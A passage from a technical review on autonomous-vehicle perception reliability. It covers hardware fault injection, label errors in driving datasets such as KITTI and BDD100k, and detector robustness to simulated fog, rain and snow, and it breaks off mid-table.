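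Replanning can correct an error that has already moved the car. When the researchers corrupted the throttle command for 30 consecutive frames, the car sped up and then braked harder than usual until it had compensated. In another run with a fault of the same length, the car didn't have enough time to stop. DriveAV also has a separate network that detects drivable space, which helped it tolerate faults where the researchers deleted an obstacle or lane from its data. Apollo has no such network and was more vulnerable to these faults.

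These defences work best against brief errors. Jha and colleagues assumed that ECC protected the memory, so each bit flip affected one calculation and the next frame started afresh. In LBC, the corrupted weight stayed in place for the whole drive, and the network had only one camera. These differences probably explain much of the gap between the no hazards Jha and colleagues found in 2,400 tests and LBC's collisions in 5.9% of runs.

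### Rain, darkness and bends

In *Early Reliability Assessment of AI-based Automotive Systems*, Hegde, Selvaraj and colleagues (2025) tested hardware faults in different weather using a method they call TIARA. They first flipped the most significant bit of each of the 7.94 million weights in the YOLOP network, one at a time, and measured how far the estimated lane centre moved in three still images per scenario. They then simulated full drives for only the 1,000 worst faults in each scenario. This took about a fortieth of the computing time needed to simulate a drive for every fault. As a check, they also simulated 400 faults that the first step had rated minor or harmless, and the car's behaviour stayed close to normal.

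The car had to stay in the middle of its lane on a straight road, on a winding road, and on a straight road where another vehicle changed lanes in front of it. The percentages below are the shares of the selected faults that raised the car's peak sideways acceleration to more than 1.5 times its fault-free value.

| Conditions | Straight | Winding | Other vehicle changes lanes | Unwanted lane changes on all three roads |
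|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 1.2% | 6.5% | 44.4% | 2 |
| Night | 2.0% | 3.1% | 66.0% | 3 |
| Rain | 7.6% | 39.7% | 44.8% | 9 |

Rain made faults much more disruptive on the winding road. Hegde and colleagues explain that the fault already distorts the estimate of the lane centre, and water droplets also disturb the camera image. The other vehicle causes problems in any weather because it hides the lane markings.

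The evidence on unwanted lane changes is weaker. If rain made no difference, a split at least as uneven as nine to two would still occur by chance about 7% of the time. The controller prevented a lane change in more than 99% of runs, even with the worst faults. The paper reports that 0.2% to 0.9% of these faults caused critical failures, which fits 1,000 runs in each type of weather. If each type of weather instead had 1,000 faults on each of three roads, there would be 3,000 runs and the range would be 0.07% to 0.3%.

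The car was also travelling at only 12 kilometres an hour, which gave the controller plenty of time. Hegde and colleagues expect more failures at higher speeds. Because the task was lane keeping, the results don't cover missed pedestrians. Faults in layers 15 to 33 had no effect on the lane estimate, but some of those layers help detect objects.

### Adding and removing objects directly

A simulation can introduce detection errors directly, without simulating their cause. Nascimento and colleagues do this by changing the information that the perception software passes to the planning software. They can remove a car, add one that doesn't exist, block out a region, delay the data or shift an object's position. The same test can represent the effect of a flipped bit, fog or an insect on the lens, and it works with any detector.

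Of 18,356 simulations of cars crossing an intersection without traffic lights, 9,661 included perception errors. Missed objects, phantom objects, blind regions, delays and errors in an object's direction all significantly increased the odds of a collision. Shifting objects in a straight line reduced the distance to the nearest vehicle but didn't significantly increase the odds of a collision.

Some earlier methods could only alter or remove objects that existed in the simulation, so they couldn't add phantom ones. Engineers using the new method still need realistic errors to inject. A single flipped bit in YOLOv3 often produced dozens or hundreds of false boxes rather than one phantom car.

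### Tests with the real computer

Software simulations can miss delays and other effects that depend on the car's computer. In hardware-in-the-loop tests, the driving software runs on that type of computer while a simulator generates the road. Hegde and colleagues repeated ten of their software simulations this way and got the same two unwanted lane changes.

*FaultGene* (Yuan and Kurdahi, 2026) used a larger setup in which CARLA sent images to an NVIDIA Jetson computer ten times a second. A driving system with separate perception, planning and control completed 97% of its overtaking manoeuvres when 1% of camera frames were missing, but only 55% when 10% were missing. Even with 10% missing, it succeeded at following another vehicle 94% of the time. Bit flips did the most harm in the control software and the least in perception, probably because fewer later steps remain to correct a control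 error.

FaultGene is a language model that writes test scenarios. An engineer gives it an ordinary scenario and the type, timing and severity of a fault, and it writes a version that imitates the fault's effects. Once it had been trained on 600 examples, about 89% of the tests it wrote for the modular system compiled and ran, compared with 55% for a language model without that training. Yuan and Kurdahi estimate that it prepares tests 72 times as fast as an engineer. Running the tests takes as long as before, so a campaign of 1,000 runs would be only 2.16 times as fast overall. The generated tests can also be too easy. With 10% of frames missing, the success rate for overtaking was 62% in the generated tests and 55% in tests that engineers prepared by hand.

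Using the real computer doesn't make the simulated road more realistic. Jha and colleagues calculated stopping distances with a model that ignores skidding, hills, banked roads and weather. Their scenarios also had no vehicle behind the car, so braking for a phantom obstacle could not cause a rear-end collision.

### One network from camera to steering

An end-to-end model replaces separate detection and planning with one network that turns camera images into a path or steering angle. LBC works this way, as does PilotNet, a lane-keeping network from NVIDIA that Yuan and Kurdahi also tested. Such a model may have no list of detected objects, so a separate tracker can't restore a missing pedestrian and engineers can't inject a phantom car as Nascimento and colleagues do. It also gives engineers fewer outputs to check. OpenPilot's separate outputs for lanes, road edges and vehicles make safety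 checks possible, while LBC outputs only five points.

The last layers also matter more because their output goes almost directly to the controls. Ranger barely protected those layers in LBC. Computing the last layer twice, as Chen and colleagues suggest, would therefore be more useful here than in a system where later software can correct a detection error.

It isn't clear whether end-to-end systems are more fragile overall. With 10% of frames missing, PilotNet completed 85% of sharp turns and the modular system 89%, but the two systems differ in too many other ways to attribute the gap to the end-to-end design. Yuan and Kurdahi tested bit flips only on the modular system. LBC and PilotNet are also small research networks, so their results may not apply to the much larger models in newer cars. A carmaker could still run an independent network alongside an end-to-end model to look for drivable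 space, as DriveAV does, and stop the car if the planned path leaves that space.

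## Missing and wrong labels in driving datasets

The hardware faults in the previous sections changed a correctly trained network. A detector can also make mistakes on fault-free hardware because the people who labelled its images missed a motorcycle or drew a box in the wrong place. These labelling errors cause different problems in training data and in test data.

### Objects that nobody labelled

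Carmakers often buy labels from specialist companies. *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions* (Kang, Arechiga and colleagues, 2022) describes a development centre for self-driving cars that sends short recordings, called scenes, to such companies and has its own experts audit the results. Auditing everything would be too expensive, so the researchers built Fixy, a program that ranks places in the recordings by how likely a label is to be missing.

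Fixy first runs a lidar detector on the scene, so each frame has two sets of 3D boxes, one from human labellers and one from the detector. Boxes that overlap with an IoU above 0.5, within a frame or between consecutive frames, count as the same object, and Fixy links them into tracks. It then discards every track that contains a human label. Some of the remaining tracks are real objects that the labellers missed, and others are false detections.

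To separate them, Fixy uses the labels that the organisation already has. For each class, it collects the volumes and speeds of the labelled boxes and fits a smooth curve to them, which is high for common values and close to zero for implausible ones, such as a speed of 300 miles an hour. A track's score is the average logarithm of its n likelihoods:

score = (1/n) × Σ ln(likelihood)

In an example from the paper, the detector reports a truck in two consecutive frames, with volumes of 44.8 and 45.9 cubic metres and a speed of 2 metres per second. The three likelihoods are 0.37, 0.39 and 0.21, so the score is −1.17. A ghost that changed size abruptly might have likelihoods of 0.37, 0.02 and 0.01 and a score of −3.17. Fixy ranks the most plausible tracks first because an object that looks normal in every way but has no label is probably real, so auditors would see the truck before the ghost.

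Kang and colleagues searched all 46 scenes in the validation set of the Lyft driving data and found errors in 32 of them, although a leading labelling company had vetted the data. They also exhaustively audited one 15-second scene of their own. It had 24 unlabelled objects, and 18 of them were among Fixy's ten highest-ranked tracks for each class. Fixy also found a motorcycle close to the car. The labelling company and an internal audit had both missed the motorcycle, which was visible for only a fraction of a second because other vehicles hid it.

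Fixy's advantage over simpler methods is less impressive than the paper's claim of up to twice the precision. In the Lyft scenes with errors, 69% of Fixy's top ten proposals were correct, compared with 32% for a hand-written consistency rule with its results in random order. Sorting those results by the detector's confidence raised the rule's precision to 39%. On the internal data, Fixy's precision was 76%, compared with 71% for the sorted rule. Fixy's 69% on the Lyft data also excludes the 14 scenes where the researchers found no errors. If those scenes produced as many proposals each, all of them false, Fixy's precision would be about 48%.

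Fixy can propose only objects that the detector reports. If the detector has learned to ignore a certain kind of object because labels were missing from its training data, Fixy will miss it too. An unusual vehicle may also get a low score because few labelled boxes resemble it.

### Errors that show up in the loss

In *Identifying Label Errors in Object Detection Datasets by Loss Inspection*, Schubert, Kahl and colleagues (2023) look for labels that disagree with a trained network. They use the loss, the number that training is meant to reduce, which measures how far the network's output is from the label. For an object's class, the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the labelled class. If the network gives "car" a probability of 0.95 and "truck" 0.02, the loss is 0.05 when the label is "car" and 3.9 when it is "truck". As long as most labels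 are right, the wrong ones should stand out by their high loss.

The method adds up the losses from both stages of a two-stage detector. Each of four types of error raises a different part of the total:

| Error | What raises the loss |
|---|---|
| Missing label | The first stage reports an object where the labels show background |
| Spurious label | Both stages see background where the label shows an object |
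| Wrong class | The second stage gives the labelled class a low probability |
| Misplaced box | The predicted and labelled positions differ |

To test this, the researchers altered 20% of the labels in BDD100k, a large driving-image dataset, with equal shares of the four types. Of the five methods compared, only loss inspection found all four types efficiently. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 55% to 57% when the network was trained on the original labels, but only 28% to 36% when the training labels also contained errors. The lower range is more realistic because a company searching for errors seldom has a clean dataset to train on.

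Schubert and colleagues then checked the 200 most suspicious places in each of four public datasets by hand:

| Images | Errors found | Spurious | Missing | Wrong class | Misplaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BDD100k | 34 | 3 | 2 | 26 | 3 |
| KITTI | 96 | 75 | 0 | 4 | 17 |
| COCO | 50 | 14 | 1 | 18 | 17 |
| Pascal VOC | 23 | 13 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

The 75 spurious labels in KITTI include repeats of the same mistake in consecutive frames, typically a box around an object hidden by a bus. The low numbers of missing labels are misleading because other disagreements produced higher losses and filled the first list. When the researchers considered only places that overlapped no existing label, the top 200 contained 125 missing labels in COCO and 175 in Pascal VOC.

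### How many labels are missing

KITTI has missing labels. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025), in *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, asked people to mark every pedestrian in 1,497 of its images, which originally had 896 pedestrian labels. At least 11 people then judged whether each box showed a real human, and at least 11 judged what the person was doing. Their answers gave each box a probability of containing a pedestrian. The number of errors depends heavily on which pedestrians count, including whether to count those in KITTI's "don't care" regions, where the original labellers didn't have to label individual objects.

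| Pedestrians counted | Missing | Misplaced |
|---|---|---|
| Any size, anywhere, probability at least 50% | 683 | 179 |
| At least 25 pixels high, outside "don't care" regions, at least 50% | 228 | 156 |
| The same, but at least 80% | 97 | 109 |
| At least 40 pixels high, outside "don't care" regions, at least 80% | 42 | 87 |

Based on the third row, Penquitt and colleagues conclude that at least 18% of the labels are missing or inaccurate. If only missing labels count, the figure from that row is 97 out of 993, or about 10%.

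For a larger study, *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, the same group (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2026) re-annotated KITTI, Cityscapes (a set of street scenes), COCO and Pascal VOC. They report 60% more labelled objects in KITTI and 5% more in Cityscapes. They call missing labels the main type of error in all four datasets, but this is true only of Cityscapes when they count only objects at least 40 pixels high on which at least 80% of annotators agree. With the same limits, missing labels in KITTI drop from 57% of the original total to 2.4%, below the 5.5% for misplaced boxes.

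The small objects still matter. KITTI's camera has a focal length of about 720 pixels, so a 1.7-metre adult who appears 40 pixels high in the image is about 31 metres away. A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour needs nearly that distance to stop.

Automatic methods find only some of these errors. In the 2025 audit, the two detectors that proposed corrections found 186 and 260 of 330 errors, and under looser rules up to 66% went unnoticed. Cheap human review can also add errors. Asking people only whether a box showed a pedestrian introduced several hundred, and Penquitt and colleagues found that low-quality corrections added more errors than they removed.

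The 2026 study also tested loss inspection on real errors, where it did worse than sorting unmatched detections by confidence. Loss inspection had F1 scores of 23% on KITTI and 26% on Cityscapes, compared with 59% and 34% for sorting by confidence. This reverses the result on injected errors, but the comparison isn't entirely fair. The confidence ranking used Grounding DINO, a newer detector that finds objects from text descriptions, while loss inspection used an older type of network. The benchmark also has no category for spurious labels, which were most of the errors loss inspection found in KITTI.

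*Learning to Detect Label Errors by Making Them* (2025) trains a network on simulated label errors. It reports better results than earlier methods on both simulated and real errors, using a corrected version of Cityscapes. With all these methods, people still have to confirm the proposed errors. In Cityscapes, reviewing every detection without a matching label would find almost all the errors, but only 1.5% of the boxes reviewed would reveal one.

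### Wrong test labels change the score

Suppose a test set contains 1,000 pedestrians, 50 of them unlabelled. A detector finds 900 of the 1,000 and also outputs 100 false boxes, so its true precision and recall are both 90%. The test set has only 950 labels, so any unlabelled pedestrian the detector finds counts as a false positive.

| Unlabelled pedestrians that the detector finds | Measured precision | Measured recall | Measured misses |
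|---|---|---|---|
| 50 of 50 | 85.0% | 89.5% | 100 |
| 45 of 50 | 85.5% | 90.0% | 95 |
| 10 of 50 | 89.0% | 93.7% | 60 |
| 0 of 50 | 90.0% | 94.7% | 50 |

In the second row, the unlabelled pedestrians are as easy to detect as the others. Measured recall is correct but measured precision is too low, so the detector looks worse than it is. In the third row, the unlabelled pedestrians are also hard to detect, and 40 of the detector's 100 misses are not counted. This row is probably closer to reality, because labellers tend to miss small, partly hidden and crowded objects, which are also hard to detect. Missing labels can therefore hide the errors that a safety test should reveal.

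Missing labels also make a detector's measured precision too low. If 50 of the 1,000 pedestrians in a test set are unlabelled, a perfect detector would find all 1,000 but have a measured precision of only 95%, because the 50 unlabelled pedestrians would count as false detections.

The corrected KITTI labels changed scores far more than this example does. Penquitt and colleagues found that YOLOv8-L, a detector trained on the original labels, fell from an AP of 74.7% to 26.7% when scored against the new ones. Grounding DINO, which had not been trained on KITTI's labels, rose from 29.2% to 39.4%, probably because some of its supposed false positives were real objects. Much of YOLOv8-L's drop comes from a change in the rules rather than from labelling mistakes, since the new labels include objects in the "don't care" regions. The ranking of the detectors stayed largely the same across the datasets,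 so a benchmark with missing labels can still be useful for choosing between detectors, even if it can't be used to measure how often they miss pedestrians.

### Wrong training labels change the detector

When the network detects an unlabelled pedestrian in a training image, training counts the detection as an error and adjusts the weights to make it less likely. The effect depends on which pedestrians lack labels. If labellers missed 5% at random, the network would see 19 labelled examples for every unlabelled one, and its confidence would fall only slightly. If they missed 60% of pedestrians standing between parked cars, the network could learn to give such pedestrians a confidence of about 0.4, and a detector with a threshold of 0.5 would discard those detections.

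Experiments show that detectors tolerate random label errors fairly well. Schubert and colleagues found that altering 20% of the BDD100k training labels lowered AP50 from 52.1% to 50.3% for one network and from 56.8% to 52.9% for a larger one. They suggest that a larger network has more capacity to memorise wrong labels, although two networks of different design are weak evidence for that. They also cite Wu and colleagues, who found that detectors tolerate some missing labels in everyday photographs, and Büttner and colleagues, who found that boxes of the wrong size significantly reduced accuracy on dental X-rays.

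Label errors in driving data could still be harmful despite these results. Real errors cluster on particular kinds of object, so they cancel out less than random ones do. An average over all objects would also barely change if the detector became much worse at finding a small group, such as pedestrians between parked cars.

An inaccurate bounding box can matter even when the class is right. In *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (2025), a practitioner warns that undersized boxes cause problems for collision avoidance. The study also describes labelling processes without a feedback loop, so the same errors can return each time a company updates its data.

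### Gaps in coverage and overlap with the test set

A dataset with perfect labels can still lack bad weather, unfamiliar places and rare road users such as wheelchair users. A label audit can't find these gaps because it only checks the images in the dataset. The BDD100k tests of loss inspection used only daytime images in clear weather because the researchers wanted the most reliable labels. Engineers can add artificial fog or snow to existing images, but that doesn't supply new places or road users.

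The number of images in a dataset is a poor guide to the range of situations it covers. The version of KITTI that Schubert and colleagues used had 7,809 images from only 21 scenes. If a situation, such as a horse on the road, occurs in one scene out of 100, the chance that none of 21 randomly chosen scenes contains it is 0.99^21, or 81%. If each of the 7,809 images came from a separate scene, about 78 would be expected to show it.

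Consecutive frames cause another problem when engineers divide data into training and test sets. At ten frames per second, a car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour moves only 1.4 metres between frames. If one frame goes into the training set and the next into the test set, the detector is tested on an image almost identical to one it was trained on. Schubert and colleagues avoided this by putting 16 whole scenes into the training set and the other five into the test set.

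Separate recordings of the same street can share buildings, signs and parked cars. If a detector is trained on one recording and tested on another, a high score may show only that it works on streets it has already seen. A carmaker that plans to operate in new cities would need test data from places outside the training set.

### Writing requirements for data

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), explicitly covers these problems. This guidance supplements the older road-vehicle standards and applies to AI in most mass-produced road vehicles. Its framework includes deriving safety requirements, considering the quality and completeness of data, and gathering evidence for a safety argument. BSI's *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for ML components* (2025) applies the framework to an object detector, though it doesn't cover every requirement.

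SMIRK, an open-source emergency braking system for pedestrians, is an earlier example with a published data specification. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, 2022) built it for a simulator and used AMLAS, a University of York method for safety cases that involve machine learning. The ODD is deliberately simple. The car drives on a rural road in clear daylight at up to 70 kilometres an hour, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. When the radar detects an object that the car would hit in less than four seconds, a YOLOv5 detector checks whether the camera image shows a pedestrian.

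The researchers started with the hazards of missing a pedestrian and braking for no reason, derived requirements for the detector from them, and then derived 20 requirements for the data:

| Group | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 7 | Images show a road from a vehicle's viewpoint and match the ODD |
| Complete | 7 | Pedestrians are 10 to 100 metres away and move at up to 15 kilometres an hour |
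| Balanced | 3 | The data represent gender and age fairly and include images without pedestrians |
| Accurate | 3 | Each box contains the whole pedestrian and is at most 10% larger than necessary in any dimension |

A table links the data requirements to the detector requirements they support. For example, the detector has to locate pedestrians to within 50 centimetres, which depends on accurate boxes and on images from the full range of distances. The label limits are strict. A box 10% too wide and 10% too high still has an IoU of 0.83 with the ideal box, whereas the misplaced boxes in the KITTI audit had IoUs below 0.5.

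Another requirement allows the detector to miss at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres. The detector in the worked example misses 10%, but its measured miss rate in the third row is 60 out of 950, or 6.3%. If all those pedestrians were within 50 metres, the detector would meet the requirement only because the labels were incomplete.

SMIRK largely avoids missing labels because the simulator records which pixels belong to the pedestrian. But in one image, what was probably a single visible pixel below a pedestrian's arm made the correct box much larger, so a reasonable detection counted as a false positive.

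Borg and colleagues kept frames from the same video together and used different pedestrian figures for development, internal testing and final verification. The simulator offered only eight suitable figures, so keeping the sets independent limited the variety in each. The development set had three figures, all adults, and the only child was in the verification set. The detector was therefore trained only on adults, and the final test could show whether it also recognised a child.

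## Snow, rain and fog added to test images

Bad weather is one of the largest gaps in driving datasets. KITTI and Cityscapes contain only clear weather, and only 0.2% of the images in BDD100k show fog, according to *Time to Shine* (Rothmeier, Huber and Knoll, 2024). Collecting more bad-weather images is slow. One project collected 1.4 million frames, but only 2.3% of them showed fog and 1.6% rain.

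Researchers use software to add weather to clear images. The existing labels stay valid as long as the objects are still visible. Engineers can test a detector on the same image with and without fog, so any change in the score comes from the fog. Real recordings rarely allow this, because the traffic and the light change along with the weather.

### Fifteen corruptions at five strengths

Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, built a benchmark from 15 image corruptions that Hendrycks and Dietterich had designed for image classifiers:

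| Group | Corruptions |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise, shot noise, impulse noise |
| Blur | defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness |
| Digital | contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG compression |

Each of the 15 corruptions has five levels of severity, which gives 75 versions of every test image. The images are everyday photographs from Pascal VOC and COCO and street scenes from Cityscapes. Developers may not train on these corruptions, because the benchmark is meant to measure how well a detector works on corruptions that were not in its training data. They can use four others, such as spatter, to check their progress.

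The main score is the mean performance under corruption (mPC):

mPC = (1/15) Σ_c (1/5) Σ_s P(c, s)

P(c, s) is the detector's AP with corruption c at severity s. The relative performance under corruption (rPC) is the share of the clean score that remains:

rPC = mPC / P(clean)

A detector that scores 40 on clean images and averages 20 over the 75 corrupted versions has an rPC of 50%. The average can hide a complete failure in one kind of weather. A detector that kept 60% of its clean score under 14 of the 15 corruptions but scored zero in snow would still have an rPC of 56%. The 15 corruptions do not include rain.

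Faster R-CNN kept 60% of its score on Pascal VOC, 50% on COCO and 33% on Cityscapes. Michaelis and colleagues suggest that the Cityscapes result was lowest because the dataset has many small objects. Part of the gap with Pascal VOC also comes from how the datasets are scored. Pascal VOC requires an IoU of only 0.5, while the other two average the score over thresholds up to 0.95, so a box that shifts slightly in the snow lowers the score on those two.

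A stronger backbone, the part of the network that extracts features from the image, raised the clean and corrupted scores by about the same amount. On COCO, four versions of Faster R-CNN with different backbones scored between 36.3 and 41.3 on clean images, and all of them lost about 18 points under corruption. The best detector in the study scored 50.6 on clean images and also lost 18 points, so its rPC of 65% is due more to its higher clean score than to a smaller loss. More elaborate final layers improved the clean score but hardly helped with corrupted images.

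The harm a corruption does is hard to predict from how much it changes the pixels. Fog and brightness shifts change almost every pixel but leave local patterns intact, whereas impulse noise does severe damage by changing only a few pixels.

### Training on images that look like paintings

Michaelis and colleagues used style transfer to give training images the textures of randomly chosen paintings while keeping the images' content. A car keeps its outline, but its surface may turn into brushstrokes, so the network has to rely more on shape. The table shows Faster R-CNN's score on clean images, its mPC and, in brackets, its rPC.

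| Training images | Pascal VOC | COCO | Cityscapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.5 → 48.6 (60%) | 36.3 → 18.2 (50%) | 36.4 → 12.2 (33%) |
| Stylised only | 68.0 → 50.0 (74%) | 21.5 → 14.1 (66%) | 28.5 → 14.7 (52%) |
| Both | 80.4 → 56.2 (70%) | 34.6 → 20.4 (59%) | 36.3 → 17.2 (47%) |

Training on both kinds of image raised the mPC by between 12% and 41% and lowered the score on clean images by at most 1.7 points. The method needs no new labels and no change to the network. On Cityscapes, the detector still lost more than half of its clean score when the images were corrupted.

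The table also shows why rPC can mislead. On COCO, the detector trained only on stylised images kept the largest share of its clean score when images were corrupted, but its clean score was so low that it still did worst on those images. Michaelis and colleagues rank detectors by mPC.

### How software adds fog

Fog droplets scatter some of an object's light away from the camera. They also scatter daylight towards it, which lays a pale veil over the scene. This second part is the airlight. Simulations combine the two:

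seen light = object light × t + airlight × (1 − t), with t = e^(−β × distance)

Here t is the share of the object's light that reaches the camera, and β measures how dense the fog is. At a visibility of 100 metres, β is about 0.03 per metre. The table applies the formula to a dark car with a brightness of 40 in front of a road at 120, with the airlight at 200, all on a scale from 0 to 255.

| Distance | t | Car | Road | Difference |
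|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fog | 1.00 | 40 | 120 | 80 |
| 25 m | 0.47 | 124 | 162 | 38 |
| 50 m | 0.22 | 164 | 182 | 18 |
| 100 m | 0.05 | 192 | 196 | 4 |

At 50 metres the car keeps 22% of its contrast with the road. At 100 metres it keeps only 5%, a difference of four brightness levels, which camera noise can easily hide.

The value of β depends on how visibility is defined, so two simulations with the same nominal visibility can produce quite different fog. The example defines visibility as the distance at which 5% of the contrast remains. *Robust Object Detection in Challenging Weather Conditions* (Gupta, Kotlyar and colleagues, 2024) uses β = 3.912 / visibility, which corresponds to 2%. At a visibility of 100 metres, this gives a β of 0.039, and the car at 50 metres keeps only 14% of its contrast.

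The formula also needs the distance to whatever each pixel shows. Gupta and colleagues estimate this distance from a single photograph with another neural network. If that network underestimates the distance to a car, the simulated fog in front of the car is too thin.

The Foggy Cityscapes dataset applies such a simulation to Cityscapes with β at 0.005, 0.01 and 0.02. By the 5% definition, these values correspond to visibilities of about 600, 300 and 150 metres. Michaelis and colleagues found that Faster R-CNN's AP fell from 36.4 without fog to 30.2, 25.1 and 18.7 at these settings. The densest fog roughly halved the score, although a car 50 metres away still kept 37% of its contrast. Adding stylised images to the training set raised the three foggy scores to 32.2, 29.9 and 26.2.

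### How software draws rain and snow

Rain and snow are harder to simulate because drops and flakes have individual shapes and positions. Gupta and colleagues first darken the photograph and, for rain, add thin fog with a visibility of more than 500 metres. They then create a layer of random noise, blur it in one direction to turn the dots into streaks, and keep only the most prominent streaks. Enlarging the layer makes the streaks look closer to the camera. They add snow in a similar way, with an extra step that makes the flakes look crystalline.

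The program blends this layer into the photograph:

new pixel = photograph × (1 − α) + layer × α

The opacity α depends on the background. At night, streaks show up mainly near lights, while in daylight they stand out against darker areas. The procedure doesn't add drops on the lens, spray from other vehicles or reflections on a wet road. Thick flakes can cover an object completely, which makes its label wrong, so Gupta and colleagues rechecked the labels by hand.

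### Increasing the weather until the detector fails

The 2019 scores describe detectors that are now old, and an average over five fixed strengths can't show how much fog a detector tolerates. *Robustness of Object Detection of Autonomous Vehicles in Adverse Weather Conditions* (Pettersen and Zhu, 2026) increases the strength of an effect from 0 to 100% in steps of 2.5%, and records the strength at which the detector's output first differs in class or position from its output on the original image. The average of these strengths over all images is the average first failure coefficient (AFFC). If a detector first fails at 40% on one image and 80% on another, its AFFC over the two is 60%.

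They tested four detectors on 100 images, 60 of them from dashcams. The last column also includes darkness, brightness, sun flare and shadow.

| Detector | Fog | Rain | Snow | All seven conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 70.0% | 62.1% | 36.5% | 71.9% |
| YOLOv11s | 61.1% | 40.2% | 15.1% | 43.5% |
| YOLOv5s | 59.0% | 39.4% | 19.3% | 43.0% |
| Detectron2 | 54.2% | 40.4% | 12.5% | 39.6% |

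Several years of development separate the two YOLO versions, but the newer one gained only half a point overall and did worse in snow.

Pettersen and Zhu's fog limit of 70% for Faster R-CNN is too generous, because 70% is the average level at which images first failed, and many failed earlier. The standard deviation was 18 points, so if the failures follow a bell curve, about one image in six failed below 52%. The 70% is also a program setting that doesn't correspond to a visibility in metres.

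The test counts only the best-recognised object in each image, so a detector could lose a distant pedestrian and still pass because it kept finding a nearby lorry. The snow scores are also questionable, because every detector's confidence fell sharply at the weakest setting and then recovered as the snow became heavier. Real snow is unlikely to have that effect, and Pettersen and Zhu attribute it to the drawing software.

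### Recognising a stop sign in time

A detector that eventually recognises a sign may still do so too late. Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, tested this at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. In the CARLA simulator, a car approaches a stop sign at 30 miles an hour (48 km/h) while five detectors analyse its camera images. Two are YOLO versions and three are transformers. The researchers calculate the stopping distance in metres as

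speed × reaction time / 3.6 + speed² / (250 × friction),

with the speed in kilometres an hour. On dry asphalt the result is about 26 metres, and the test uses 25.55. By that distance, the average confidence of the five detectors has to reach 0.75. A confidence below 0.20 counts as zero, so if one detector misses the sign, the other four need an average of 0.94.

The first set of tests combined different levels of cloud, rain, fog and sun position with objects that hid the sign, for a total of 972 scenarios. Another 1,056 used harsher conditions. Many scenarios caused no difficulty. Fog and a low sun did the most harm among the weather settings. Vassilev and colleagues describe four of the failures from the first set in detail, all with a parked ambulance partly hiding the sign:

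| Weather | Average confidence at 25.55 m | Distance at which it reached 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | about 0 | under 13.55 m |
| Rain at night | about 0 | about 12.55 m |
| Rain and some cloud by day | 0.05 | 11 to 12 m |
| Cloud, rain and fog at night | about 0 | 11 to 12 m |

The ambulance caused most of the delay in recognition in these cases, and the weather added only a metre or two. In the rain at night, however, the confidence rose to 0.68, fell to 0.55 and then rose again. Software that had begun to brake might stop braking when the confidence dropped.

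The test is too lenient in rain because it uses the dry stopping distance throughout. Vassilev and colleagues give 0.25 as an example friction coefficient for wet asphalt, which yields a stopping distance of 50.7 metres in their formula. A car in heavy rain would have to recognise the sign at about twice the dry distance, from a worse image.

They also use the standard deviation of the five confidences as a warning, since detectors tend to disagree in difficult conditions. But in the worst case, when all five detectors miss the sign, the standard deviation is zero, and a system that relied on disagreement alone would raise no alarm.

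### Weather images on a small computer

*Hardware-Aware Characterization of Edge AI Inference under LLM-Driven Fault Injection* (Pasandideh, Azarafza and Rettberg, 2026) tested recent YOLO versions on an NVIDIA Jetson Nano, a small embedded computer. A language model wrote 7,950 descriptions of problems such as fog, ice, darkness and lens distortion. An image generator then altered pictures from a small indoor robot to match the descriptions, producing a set of 350,751 images.

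On average, YOLOv10s kept 89% of the detections it made on the original images, and YOLOv11s and YOLO2026n each kept 92%. No model fell below 70% on any group of images. Running speed hardly changed, which is unsurprising because a network does much the same arithmetic on a foggy frame as on a clear one.

These figures don't show that newer detectors have solved the problem, even though they look far better than the 33% on Cityscapes. The robot drove through a warehouse and its view of objects was from only one direction, so the test included nothing like a pedestrian 50 metres away in fog. The averages also combine results for weather and camera faults. An image generator can repaint an object beyond recognition, in which case failing to detect it may be correct.

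### Training on synthetic weather

Rothmeier and colleagues trained detectors on entirely synthetic scenes. They used ChatGPT to write 300 descriptions each of traffic in fog, rain and snow, and the image generator Midjourney to turn these into about 18,000 pictures. They then selected 1,538 pictures and labelled the cars in them.

They then fine-tuned four detectors, which means they continued training networks already trained on COCO. One version used 1,024 clear images, and the other replaced half of them with synthetic bad-weather images. The table gives the AP for cars in fog, averaged over several test sets.

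| Detector | Before fine-tuning | Clear images only | Half synthetic fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 50.0 | 49.2 | 53.2 |
| FCOS | 44.8 | 41.0 | 42.1 |
| RetinaNet | 45.0 | 38.3 | 41.0 |
| SSD | 21.8 | 22.4 | 23.7 |

Fine-tuning on synthetic fog gave better results than fine-tuning on clear images in all four cases, and Rothmeier and colleagues report a gain of 8.1% for Faster R-CNN. However, FCOS and RetinaNet did better before any fine-tuning. The researchers consider that comparison unfair because COCO is so much larger than their own dataset. On these results, an engineer would still choose not to fine-tune those two detectors.

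In snow, the best version of Faster R-CNN scored 5.2% higher than the one trained on clear images. The gain in rain was small, perhaps because many of the rainy test images looked almost clear. Scores in fog and snow rose as the share of synthetic training images increased to 80%, but dropped sharply when all of them were synthetic.

Training a detector on more synthetic weather doesn't always improve it. Pettersen and Zhu tested detectors that a student racing team at Oxford Brookes University uses to find traffic cones. Training with synthetic weather and lighting raised the average AFFC from 83.9% to 89.6%, with the largest gain in sun flare, from 65% to 92.5%. Further rounds of training brought no more improvement. In snow, the best retrained detector scored 69.7%, below the original's 72.4%.

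Gupta and colleagues compared real and synthetic training images. They trained YOLOv5 on clear images from BDD100k plus about 1,000 images for each kind of weather, then tested it on real photographs of severe weather from another dataset, DAWN. The sources of synthetic images included a generative adversarial network (GAN), which learns to turn clear scenes into bad-weather ones, and style transfer from photographs of bad weather. The scores are mean average precision in percent.

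| Added to the clear images | Fog | Rain | Snow | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
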